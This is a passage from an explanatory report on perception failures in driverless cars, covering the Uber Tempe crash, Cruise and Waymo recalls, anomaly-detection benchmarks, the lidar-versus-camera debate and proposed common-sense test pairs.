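Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate of build-up, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and the car had 1.2 seconds left when the software recognised the emergency. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the driver took over. It did not alert the driver when the pause began. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the pause because of concern about false alarms, which also led other manufacturers to suppress reactions to crossing traffic.

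After the pause, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only soften an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

The delay probably made the impact a good deal faster. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police tests found that the car could brake on that road at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity. If braking had begun at that point, and the brakes had needed half a second to take hold, the stopping formula gives an impact at about 27 mph instead of 39. The car had slowed a little before it hit her, but largely because it was approaching a planned right turn.

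#### The driver and the company

The safety driver was streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time. She looked down for the last time 6 seconds before the impact, just before the radar first detected the pedestrian, and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking in time to prevent the crash. It named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

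The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. In the autumn of 2017 it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, and investigators found no evidence that it had ever checked the video recordings of this driver. Uber expected its software to make mistakes, but the only backup was a distracted driver. The Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking were off whenever Uber's system was on, partly because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies.

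### A pickup towed at an angle

In Tempe, a series of wrong labels produced the wrong forecasts, but a forecast can also be wrong when there is no sign of a wrong label. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was driving straight along a central turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the neighbouring lane. A Waymo car coming up from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody.

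Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) for recall 24E-013 attributes these collisions to software that "may have incorrectly predicted the future motion of the towed vehicle". The report does not mention a wrong label, and its field for the cause of the defect is empty. Waymo had updated all 444 recalled cars by 12 January, a month before it filed the report.

The label "vehicle" would have been correct here but still misleading. A car moving under its own power goes roughly where its body and wheels point, while a towed car goes where the tow truck takes it. Suppose a towed pickup is moving at 10 metres per second with its body at 15 degrees to the road, and a forecaster assumes it is moving under its own power. The forecaster would expect the pickup to drift sideways by 2.6 metres every second and leave the lane almost at once, when it would actually stay in the lane. Waymo does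 not explain whether its software made this particular mistake, but an error of this kind would fit the description.

A forecast has an advantage over a label because the car can check it. One second after making a one-second forecast, the car can measure where the object went. If the pickup repeatedly fails to go where the software predicted, the car has reason to stay farther back, even if it has no concept of towing.

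Waymo calls the configuration exceptionally rare, which is plausible even after two collisions with the same pickup. The collisions do show a weakness of fleets, because cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake. Several cars can misjudge the same unusual vehicle before anyone changes the code.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Ten weeks earlier, on the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had run over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published a technical investigation by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired, with many passages redacted. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the published timelines and drew harsher conclusions from them.

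The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan had pulled away side by side from a green light. The pedestrian stepped against the signal into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

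According to Exponent, the robotaxi's software accurately detected, labelled and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan until the Nissan hit the pedestrian. The paths it predicted for the two were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not what would happen if they hit each other.

Within a second of the Nissan hitting the pedestrian, the robotaxi was labelling and tracking her only intermittently. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. It sent its first braking command 0.25 seconds before impact, because it had detected "occupied space" ahead, not because it was tracking a person. It was still travelling at 18.6 mph when it hit her.

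#### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software decided whether the car should stay put or pull out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car had hit it, and how severe the collision seemed. To locate the impact, the software used the object's tracked position just before contact.

The car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidars, which could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software tracked her as beside the car when she was in front of it, and classified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop. It was already in that lane, but because a lane edge was mislabelled on its map, the software did not accept the spot. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second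 and then drove on at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath.

The car had several signs that something was wrong. A camera on its left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but neither labelled nor tracked them. Her body resisted the car's motion, which triggered the traction control and made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others. The software classified this as a fault in the car, and the car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact. If it hadn't, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, according to material that Koopman cites.

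Exponent found that the intermittent label did not contribute to the pullover. After a collision, Cruise's software treated every object that was not a vehicle like a pedestrian, even one it could not identify, so a missing label would not have changed its response to a pedestrian. The response failed because it relied on an accurate position and on a map.

Abuelsamid (2024), in *Automated Driving Isn't Magic and Shouldn't Be Treated as Such*, attributes the crash to a lack of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. This is a fair description of the software's behaviour. The software had tracked a person for more than half a minute before the person disappeared close to the car. The car then hit something, and the software did not connect the two events. Abuelsamid recommends fixed rules that keep hidden objects in the car's model of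 the scene, and others that limit the damage when perception fails.

### Better recognition or more caution?

These cases seem to support the view that perception is the bottleneck, since in each one the car was able to steer or brake as required. But "perception" is a broad term here, and a car can also avoid harm by responding more carefully to a scene it has not understood. Better perception and more careful responses would have had different effects in each case.

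| Event | Better recognition | More caution with the same recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Would have prevented it | Would at least have made it less severe |
| Towed pickup | A correct label might not have helped | Would probably have prevented it |
| Cruise, first impact | Little help once she was in the lane | Might have prevented it |
| Cruise, dragging | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it |

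Uber replayed the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software. The newer version identified the pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. However, Uber had by then also made the software keep an object's history when its label changed and allow for pedestrians who cross midblock, so the replay cannot show how much of the improvement came from better labels.

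Volvo simulated what the car's standard emergency braking would have done if Uber had left it on. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the simulation mainly shows that there was enough time to brake. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, is more convincing on perception because it used a real XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. An ordinary family car on sale in 2017 could therefore recognise enough to avoid a collision or reduce its speed before impact.

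Even Uber's own software could have done better with the labels it had. A label that switches back and forth for a second is evidence that the software has not reliably identified the object. The car could have responded by braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, from 3.8 seconds before the impact, when it was about 72 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. That is softer than most of the phantom braking that Tesla owners complained about. The car would have reached the crossing point 0.9 seconds later than it did, at 24 mph instead of 39. A person walks more than a metre in that time, which might have taken her clear of the car, and the lower speed would also have left much more room for an emergency stop.

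The first Cruise impact is more disputed. Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact, which is when she landed in its lane. No perception system recognises a tumbling person instantly, so faster recognition at that point could only have made the impact less severe. But the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so a car that braked for a violent collision in the next lane would have had about 2 seconds to react and still avoid her. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the impact may not have been avoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which is hard to reconcile with its own figure. It also judged that a human driver would probably have hit her.

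Koopman objects to what the robotaxi did even earlier. While the pedestrian was walking through its lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted, correctly, that she would be gone by the time it arrived. But California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when they approach someone in a crosswalk, and one reason to do so is that people in traffic get into trouble that nobody predicted. NHTSA's investigation of Cruise also covered two public reports of its cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks. This part of the record concerns judgement about a scene that the car had recognised.

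The dragging was the easiest part to prevent. A rule that the car stay put after hitting something that might be a person, until a human had checked, would have been enough, even if the car had not detected the woman underneath it. Koopman argues for such a check by Cruise's remote staff, who connected to the car only when it was already moving. Cruise instead changed the collision software, in a recall of 950 systems, and reported that with the update the car would have remained stationary. It estimated that the old software could have led to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

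Perception errors contributed to the death in Tempe and the dragging in San Francisco, but how much harm they did depended on how the designers had programmed the car to respond when its perception of the scene was uncertain. In both cases, the car's own data contained evidence of that uncertainty. These crashes are therefore not enough to show that perception is the bottleneck.

Still, caution cannot fully replace recognition. Cruise already had a strained relationship with San Francisco because its cars blocked roads and got in the way of emergency crews, and a robotaxi that stops after every unexplained bump would do more of that. Slowing down for every unstable label is practical only if labels are usually stable, and the NTSB does not report how often Uber's software reclassified harmless objects. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second pause and reported no increase in false alarms,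 but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

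## Objects the system was never trained on

The changing labels in Uber's software were at least a sign of trouble. Software can also give an unfamiliar object a single wrong label and keep it with high confidence, because most classifiers choose from a fixed list of categories that has no entry for things nobody thought of.

### Why a fixed list has no place for a new object

A classifier gives each category $k$ on its list a score $z_k$. It usually turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

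$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These probabilities always add up to 100%, so the classifier has to divide that total among the categories it has. Suppose the list contains only car, pedestrian and cyclist. A real pedestrian gets scores of 0, 4 and 0, which makes "pedestrian" 96% likely. A mattress standing on its end resembles none of the three and gets −10, −6 and −10. Its probability of being a pedestrian is also 96%, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. A high probability therefore means only that one category fits much better than the others, and the fit may still be poor.

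The car may also ignore the mattress. Object detectors normally have a "background" option for parts of the image that contain nothing of interest, and during training anything unlabelled counts as background. If a few unlabelled mattresses appear in the training images, the detector learns to ignore them. Adding an "other" category does not solve the problem by itself. Uber's software had one, but it predicted that anything in that category would stay still.

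Experiments confirm that a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether an object is unfamiliar. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) compares methods for finding unfamiliar objects in road images. Each method is scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores for finding more of the objects with fewer false alarms. Older methods based on the classifier's confidence, or on a simple distance from the training data, scored below 15 on large anomalies and below 12 on small obstacles. A newer method that assesses whole regions of the image scored 69.8 on the small obstacles.

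### New objects, new appearances and new combinations

A mattress is new to a system that has no category for it. Other surprises involve things the system has categories for, and these need different remedies.

A familiar object can have an unfamiliar appearance. The trailer in Williston was part of a truck, but the camera's software had learnt to recognise vehicles from behind. Weather can have a similar effect. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran five camera-based detectors on a stop sign, mostly in simulation. They tested whether the detectors' average confidence was high enough while the car still had room to stop. Fog and low sun impaired detection the most, and the effect grew with distance. More training images of stop signs in fog would probably help with this, but they would not teach a detector to recognise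 a different object, such as a mattress.

Familiar things can also form an unfamiliar combination, such as a pickup towed backwards at an angle. Cognata, a company that builds driving simulators, found that image-recognition software mistook pictures of cyclists on the back of a van for real cyclists, according to MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded*. Each part of such an image may look normal, so a method that searches for strange-looking patches can easily miss the unusual way the parts fit together.

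Vassilev and colleagues write that the only known way to close the gap with human drivers is to train on data for every possible road condition, which they consider very hard. The methods below are meant only to help the car notice that something is unfamiliar, or avoid an object without knowing what it is.

### Scoring how unfamiliar something looks

An out-of-distribution score is a number that should be high when an input is unlike the training data. The simplest is low confidence, which has the weakness described above. A better one, the energy score, is based on the overall level of the category scores, $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. This level is about 4 for the pedestrian and about −6 for the mattress, so the two are easy to tell apart. But the energy score works only if the network gives mattresses low scores in every category, and ordinary training does not require this.

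Anomaly segmentation calculates such a score for every part of an image and marks the regions that fit no known category. PixOOD is a leading method that needs no examples of anomalies. As de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, explain, it works roughly like this:

1. A large pretrained vision network converts each small patch of the image, such as 14 by 14 pixels, into a list of numbers that describes it.
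2. During training, the method stores 1,000 typical patches for each of 19 categories, such as road, building and car.
3. On a new image, it measures how close each patch is to the nearest stored example of each category, and combines this with a classifier's score for that category.
4. It works out $F_c$, the fraction of genuine training patches of category $c$ that fit the category no better than the new patch does.
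5. The anomaly score is $1 - \max_c F_c$.

If a patch fits "road" no better than the worst 2% of real road patches, and fits every other category even less well, its anomaly score is 0.98.

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how probable a patch's description is under each known category and adds up the results, weighted by how common each category is. A low total means the patch is unfamiliar. A second model then divides the image into objects, so that all the pixels of one object get a similar score. This model also takes the words "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and the method cancels any alarm in the regions that match them. This removes a false alarm over a drawing on the road, but it could also remove a correct alarm if the model mistook a flat obstacle for part of the road.

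### How many false alarms?

Researchers usually compare these methods by setting the alarm threshold to catch 95% of anomalous pixels, then measuring the share of normal pixels that also trigger the alarm. That share can be very low. *LARAD* (2026), which takes the scene's layout into account, reports 2.51% on large anomalies and 0.07% on small obstacles in a widely used benchmark, SegmentMeIfYouCan. When Delić and colleagues compared SAFe with an earlier method, UNO, the results varied much more between tests than between the two methods.

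| Method | Test | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| SAFe | SegmentMeIfYouCan, small obstacles | 0.04% |
| SAFe | SegmentMeIfYouCan, large anomalies | 4.1% |
| SAFe | PANIC | 23.4% |
| UNO | SegmentMeIfYouCan, large anomalies | 2.0% |
| UNO | ISSU anomalies, trained on ISSU images | 3.0% |
| UNO | ISSU anomalies, trained on Cityscapes images | 92.9% |
| PixOOD, small version | LostAndFound, road area only | 1.8% |
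| PixOOD, small version | LostAndFound, whole image | 70.5% |

UNO's two results on ISSU are for the same still images. When the training images came from a different collection, UNO had to mark nearly everything as anomalous to catch 95% of the anomalies. SAFe's rates were steadier, at 17.7% and 16.9%, but still high. A method that detects what is unlike its training data will also react to an ordinary street in a city it was not trained on.

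Most benchmarks leave out everything beyond the road and pavement. When De Martino and colleagues included buildings, trees and sky, and changed nothing else, PixOOD's false-alarm rate rose from 1.8% to 70.5%. The higher figure overstates the problem for driving, because a car can reasonably ignore alarms in the sky. But a chain or a low branch across the road may appear in front of trees or sky, and a car that ignores those regions could miss it.

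Even the lowest rates are hard to interpret in terms of safety. A camera image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has about 2.1 million pixels, and 0.04% of them is about 840, enough for a false obstacle 29 pixels square. The tyre fragment from the debris example was only four pixels wide. The benchmarks pool pixels, so one anomaly that covers 100,000 pixels counts as much as 6,000 such fragments. A method could therefore reach 95% detection while missing many of the smallest objects. On another test, *LARAD* is less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles because it relies on layout.

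The test sets are also small. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) describes two commonly used sets, one with 60 images and the other with 110. A camera that takes ten pictures a second would collect 110 images in eleven seconds. Researchers can use such small sets to rank methods, but not to estimate how often a car would brake unnecessarily in a year.

Finally, the method has to be fast enough. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and in that time a car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres. De Martino and colleagues got a version of PixOOD to process 75 images a second on a computer small enough for a vehicle. At the image size used in that test, it wrongly marked 37% of normal pixels when set to detect 95% of obstacle pixels in railway scenes with artificial obstacles. With larger images, the rate was 30%. At least for PixOOD, the main problem is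 now false alarms rather than speed.

### Detectors that accept any description

An open-vocabulary detector replaces the fixed list with text. It typically builds on a model such as CLIP, which learnt from a very large number of images with captions. CLIP converts an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, and measures how well they match by the angle between them:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

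An engineer can then have the system look for mattresses by typing "mattress", without collecting or labelling any pictures of them. This improves on a fixed list of categories because adding a new one takes seconds.

On benchmarks, such methods perform about as well as the best alternatives. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 2.89% at a 95% detection rate on the large anomalies of SegmentMeIfYouCan. On a test with small obstacles, the method's results improved further when it also received text prompts describing possible anomalies.

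That improvement also shows the main limitation, which is that somebody has to think of the prompts. Delić and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier method that depends on a hand-made dictionary of concepts. The list of phrases is now longer and easier to extend, but it is still fixed during any given drive. If the software has to choose the best match from that list, an object that fits none of the phrases will still be given the nearest one, just as the mattress was labelled a pedestrian.

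One response is to ask the model an open question, such as what in the scene might be dangerous. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested how much the question affects what models report. Four language models received written descriptions of chest scans that contained a small growth and a separate life-threatening finding. The models mentioned the life-threatening finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of cases when asked for a detailed assessment of the growth. The effect also appeared in 36 driving scenarios, but was weaker because the hazards were more conspicuous. In a smaller test of 24 scenarios, a second, open-ended check recovered every omitted finding.

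Shin tested language models on text, mostly in radiology, so the percentages do not apply to a detector in a car. But the experiment suggests that a model that can recognise something may still not report it when the prompt is about something else.

### Maps of occupied space

An occupancy map does without names altogether. It divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates for each one the probability that something fills it. When a lidar pulse comes back from a cell, the probability goes up. When a pulse passes through a cell and comes back from farther away, the probability goes down. The usual calculation works with odds:

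$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{measurement} \mid \text{filled})}{P(\text{measurement} \mid \text{empty})}$$

Suppose a cell in the car's map starts at even odds of being filled, and a returning lidar pulse is four times as likely if the cell is filled as if it is empty. After three returns, the odds that it is filled are 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%. The calculation is the same whether the cell contains a mattress, a moose or part of an aeroplane. Cars without lidar can build similar maps with a network that estimates depth from camera images, but that network has learnt from examples and may be wrong about unfamiliar shapes.

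The Cruise robotaxi used something like this when it braked for "occupied space" after losing track of the pedestrian. The train system that treats every obstacle as a cube works on the same principle.

Researchers usually score occupancy maps by how well the predicted filled cells overlap with the real ones. This score cannot be compared with a false-alarm rate at 95% detection, but a rough calculation shows why false alarms matter here too. A map covering 100 by 40 metres to a height of 4 metres, in 20-centimetre cells, has 2 million cells. If the car updates the map ten times a second, and one empty cell in a million wrongly appears filled each time, the map contains about 20 false obstacles every second. Designers can remove most of them by ignoring filled cells that have no filled neighbours or that appear only briefly, but this filter also makes the car more likely to miss a real object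 that is very thin.

### Does geometry make recognition unnecessary?

Supporters of lidar have a strong argument that a car can avoid an object without recognizing it. The car needs to know only that something solid is in its path and how far away it is. Lidar measures both directly, because a laser pulse bounces off a solid object whether or not the system was trained on anything like it. On this view, unfamiliar objects are no obstacle to safety, because the car can stop for all of them. Hackaday's *Self-Driving Cars And The Fight Over The Necessity Of Lidar* gives the hypothetical example of a camera system that puts the chance of an object ahead at 29%, when radar or lidar has already detected something large and solid on the road. The Tempe crash also supports the argument, since Uber's lidar detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact and the car did not need to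 classify her correctly to stop.

The argument works well for a mattress, a fallen boulder or a truck lying on its side. It does less well in other situations.

| In the car's path | What lidar typically records | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| Steam from a manhole | Points hanging in the air | Drive on, perhaps more slowly |
| Spray behind a truck | Points that move with the traffic | Keep a greater distance |
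| Leaves on a thin branch | A real object | Often drive on |
| Thin chain | A few points, or none | Stop |
| Deep, still water | Few points, or a flat surface | Stop |
| Picture of a cyclist on a van | A flat panel | Treat it as a van |

The droplets in steam and spray scatter laser light, so an occupancy map can show the space they fill as occupied even though a car can drive through it. Vassilev and colleagues note that droplets in heavy rain can make it hard for lidar to detect objects, though Hackaday plays down the effect of rain and fog. Some lidars record several echoes from each pulse, and an echo from behind the steam helps to show that it isn't solid. When the cloud is too thick for that, the car has to recognise the steam or stop for it. Lidar measures foliage correctly, but the car still has to judge whether it is worth avoiding.

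Water causes the more dangerous error. A lidar pulse sent from a car's roof hits still water some way ahead at a shallow angle, and most of it reflects away from the car. The lidar map may then have a gap where the water is, or show a level surface that looks like a good road, and in either case it does not show how deep the water is. Glass is difficult for a related reason. Danny Atsmon, Cognata's chief executive, told MIT Technology Review that lidar cannot sense glass, that radar senses mainly metal, and that images can fool a camera.

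Geometry works better than recognition for the picture of cyclists on the van, because lidar measures a flat panel moving with the van, and no cyclist has that shape. This is a reason to use lidar as well as cameras, but the car still needs recognition because lidar can't tell a red traffic light from a green one, as Atsmon also pointed out.

Occupancy maps are also limited for moving objects, because they can show how filled cells have moved but not where they are likely to move next. Geometry can therefore replace recognition at most for objects that are solid, large enough to measure and unlikely to move.

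### Chains and gates

Waymo's cars had lidar, radar and cameras and still drove into thin chains. In May 2025 the company recalled the software of 1,212 cars. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions with "chains, gates, and other gate-like roadway barriers". NHTSA had identified seven of them between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. Nobody was injured in the sixteen collisions.

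The regulator had opened an investigation in May 2024, after 22 reports of crashes and possible traffic violations, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-2*. Some of the crashes involved what the agency called "clearly visible objects", according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). The agency closed the investigation in July 2025, citing this recall and the earlier one over the utility pole. By then it had counted 367 reports, 109 of them crashes and one with an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

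Waymo attributes the collisions either to how its software detected the barrier or to how it responded, and the company left the field for the cause blank. The software may have failed to register the chain as an obstacle, or it may have registered something and treated it as harmless, much as it gave the utility pole a low damage score.

Gaps between the laser beams could explain why a lidar misses a distant chain. If the scan lines are 0.1 degrees apart (an assumption, not Waymo's figure), they are 5 centimetres apart at 30 metres, and a level chain one centimetre thick can hang between them. But a car at 20 km/h on a dry road needs only about 5 metres to stop, and at that distance the lines are less than a centimetre apart. A slow car should therefore get returns from the chain while it can still stop. Waymo does not give the speeds. If they were low, the software more likely discarded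 or misjudged the few points it received.

Waymo's remedy changed only the software. The new version was released on 7 November 2024 and reached the whole fleet by 26 December, more than four months before the company decided on a recall. Waymo states that it "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. A software-only remedy also suggests that the sensors were already collecting much of the information the cars needed, which supports the case for lidar. However, Waymo gives no collision rate from before or after the change. The last known collision happened while the new version was still being installed across the fleet, and the recall report does not state which version that car was running.

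The recall is still evidence against the claim that a car that can measure solid objects does not need to recognize them. If the software did not detect the chain, measurement was not enough to find it. If it did, the software still had to classify a few points in mid-air as a barrier rather than a twig. The posts on either side help people recognize the barrier, as does knowing what a chain between two posts is for.

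The case also shows that novelty doesn't explain every failure, because an object can remain difficult for a driverless car long after its developers know about it. Chains and gates are common, and Waymo had identified them as "an area for improvement" before NHTSA began its investigation. The collisions continued while the company worked on the problem.

### The dispute over cameras alone

Unlike Waymo, Tesla does not use lidar, and it began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Hackaday reports that some models built from 2023 have radar again, but NHTSA describes Full Self-Driving as relying exclusively on cameras.

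There are serious arguments for using cameras alone. People drive mainly by sight, so light carries enough information for driving, at least in principle. Cameras are cheap, and a car needs them anyway to read signs and traffic lights. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that extra sensors can reduce safety because the software has to decide which one to rely on when they disagree. The calculation for two sensors showed that this trade-off is real. Some complaints about needless braking in Teslas coincided with the switch to cameras alone, but incidents later fell, and the regulator closed its investigation, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

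Critics can answer that disagreement between sensors is useful because it shows that one of them is wrong. A car with one type of sensor may make the same error without any sign of it. Human eyes are also a demanding standard, since people squint, shade their eyes, move their heads and slow down when they can't see.

In March 2026, NHTSA reported on nine crashes in its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and airborne dust. One person died and another was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. The agency also found crashes in Tesla's records in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

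Vehicles are among the most common objects on the road, so these failures had little to do with object categories missing from the training data. A blinded camera produces images unlike those the system was trained on, even when the scene is common.

Tesla began work on an improved warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 Tesla also presented a technique called direct photon counting as a breakthrough that eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

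In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked for much more detail, including the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Those figures would help to settle the dispute. The agency also requested everything related to an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone does not reveal what Tesla's engineers concluded. The investigation has reached the stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

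NHTSA found that Tesla's system often failed to detect when visibility was too poor for its cameras. This doesn't prove that cameras alone can't be safe enough. Nine crashes among about 3.2 million cars is a small number, although NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The agency has also not compared these cars with similar ones that have radar or lidar.

How much a second type of sensor would reduce that weakness depends on the sensor and the conditions. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works well in glare, but fog and dust scatter its laser pulses too. Radar's longer waves pass through fog and dust more easily. The evidence on poor visibility therefore supports adding some sensor besides cameras more strongly than it supports adding lidar in particular.

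The question has become more pressing since 3 September 2026, when Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), these cars have no steering wheel or pedals. In the cars under investigation, a driver could have taken over after a timely warning. A Cybercab that loses its view must detect this and slow down by itself.

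## Common sense: understanding what a scene means

A car with a clear view of every object can still misinterpret the scene. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In the first, a pedestrian is resting a hand on a pole fixed in the ground. A driver should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then drive on. In the second, a road worker is holding the pole, and the driver should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

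In one scene, a person is near a stop sign whose pole is fixed in the ground. In the other, the person is holding the pole. Any adequate training set contains people, poles and stop signs, so none of these objects is new to the detector. But even if it labels all three correctly, it could give the planner the same list for both scenes.

Koopman mentions several clues that would help, but none is conclusive. The worker is probably wearing high-visibility clothing, but Koopman's team found that an early perception system had difficulty detecting people in bright yellow, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones. There may be roadworks nearby, though they could be around a corner. A fixed pole usually stands beside the road rather than on it. A detailed map might show the permanent signs, but maps contain errors.

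### A definition narrow enough to test

Koopman writes that machine learning has no common sense and is uneven at imitating it. That is hard to check as it stands, because "common sense" can stretch to cover any mistake that a person would not have made. For driving, a narrower definition will do. Common sense is background knowledge about:

- physical consequences, such as what deep water does to a car
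- people's intentions, such as why a driver is edging forward at a junction
- what signs and gestures require in context, such as whether a stop sign in a crossing guard's hand applies at this moment

The car does not have to explain any of this. It only has to behave as a competent driver with that knowledge would.

Raichelgauz, in *Autonomous cars need common sense*, argues that developers should measure a car's common sense all the time, including on trips where nothing goes wrong. He is the chief executive of Autobrains, a competitor of Waymo, so he has an interest in saying that the leading company lacks something. But he asks good questions, such as whether the car allows for pedestrians behind a parked truck and whether it follows temporary construction signs when they contradict the lane markings. He wants to measure understanding rather than outcomes but does not say how. Nobody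 can observe understanding directly, but an engineer can observe whether the car slows down beside the truck, even if nobody steps out from behind it.

Koopman's stop signs suggest a test in which each item is a pair of scenes that contain nearly the same things but call for different behaviour.

| Knowledge | First scene | Second scene |
|---|---|---|
| Physical consequences | Water across the lane, with kerb and markings visible through it: slow down and drive on | Water across the lane, with kerb and markings out of sight: stop |
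| Intentions | Child at the kerb, holding a ball and a parent's hand: pass slowly | Child at the kerb, alone, watching a ball roll into the road: prepare to stop |
| Signs and gestures | Crossing guard holding out a stop paddle: stay stopped | Crossing guard with the paddle hanging at their side: disregard the paddle |

The score should be the share of pairs in which the car handles both scenes correctly. A car that ignores the difference behaves the same way in both scenes, so it would score 50% if scenes were counted separately, but it gets none of the pairs right. A car that picks one of the two responses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right on average. If a car handles each scene correctly with probability $q$, and its errors are independent, it gets $q^2$ of the pairs right, so 90% of scenes right means 81% of pairs right. The pairs also have to be new to the developer, who could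 otherwise train the car on the answers.

Some of this knowledge is local. Koopman's examples include streets that close for foot races and chairs that residents put out to reserve parking spaces. A good driver from another country might not know what such a chair means. A fair test would therefore cover only what a competent driver new to the area could work out from the scene.

### Four crash reports

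Waymo's crash reports to NHTSA contain real versions of Koopman's example. NHTSA's *Report 30270-6661* describes a Waymo car that stopped at a San Francisco intersection in October 2023 because of a stop sign that somebody had leaned against a barrier near the corner. A pickup truck then hit the car from behind. The car had recognised the sign correctly, but that doesn't settle whether it should have obeyed a sign in that position. Some human drivers would probably have stopped too.

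In August 2025 a Waymo car in Paradise Valley, Arizona, came to an automated flagger, a machine with a movable arm that replaces a worker holding a sign. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-11594*, the car stopped to yield, and the arm came down on the front of the car. The car then drove forward at 2 mph and pushed against the arm. The damage was minor. The car had evidently recognised that it had to stop for the device, but not where to stop or for how long.

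The cars can also read a scene well. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Los Angeles had a green light but slowed for a uniformed police officer standing partly in the road and directing traffic, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13664*. Giving the officer priority over the light fits the definition of common sense, but the car and an SUV still collided. NHTSA's *Report 30270-9039* describes a car in San Francisco that stopped for a traffic officer in November 2024 and then reversed about one car length while the light was red. That trip also ended in a collision, with a pickup truck.

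These reports show that a car can recognize part of what a sign or gesture requires and miss the rest. Companies file them only after a crash, so the reports cannot show how often the cars get such scenes right.

### Floodwater on a 40 mph road

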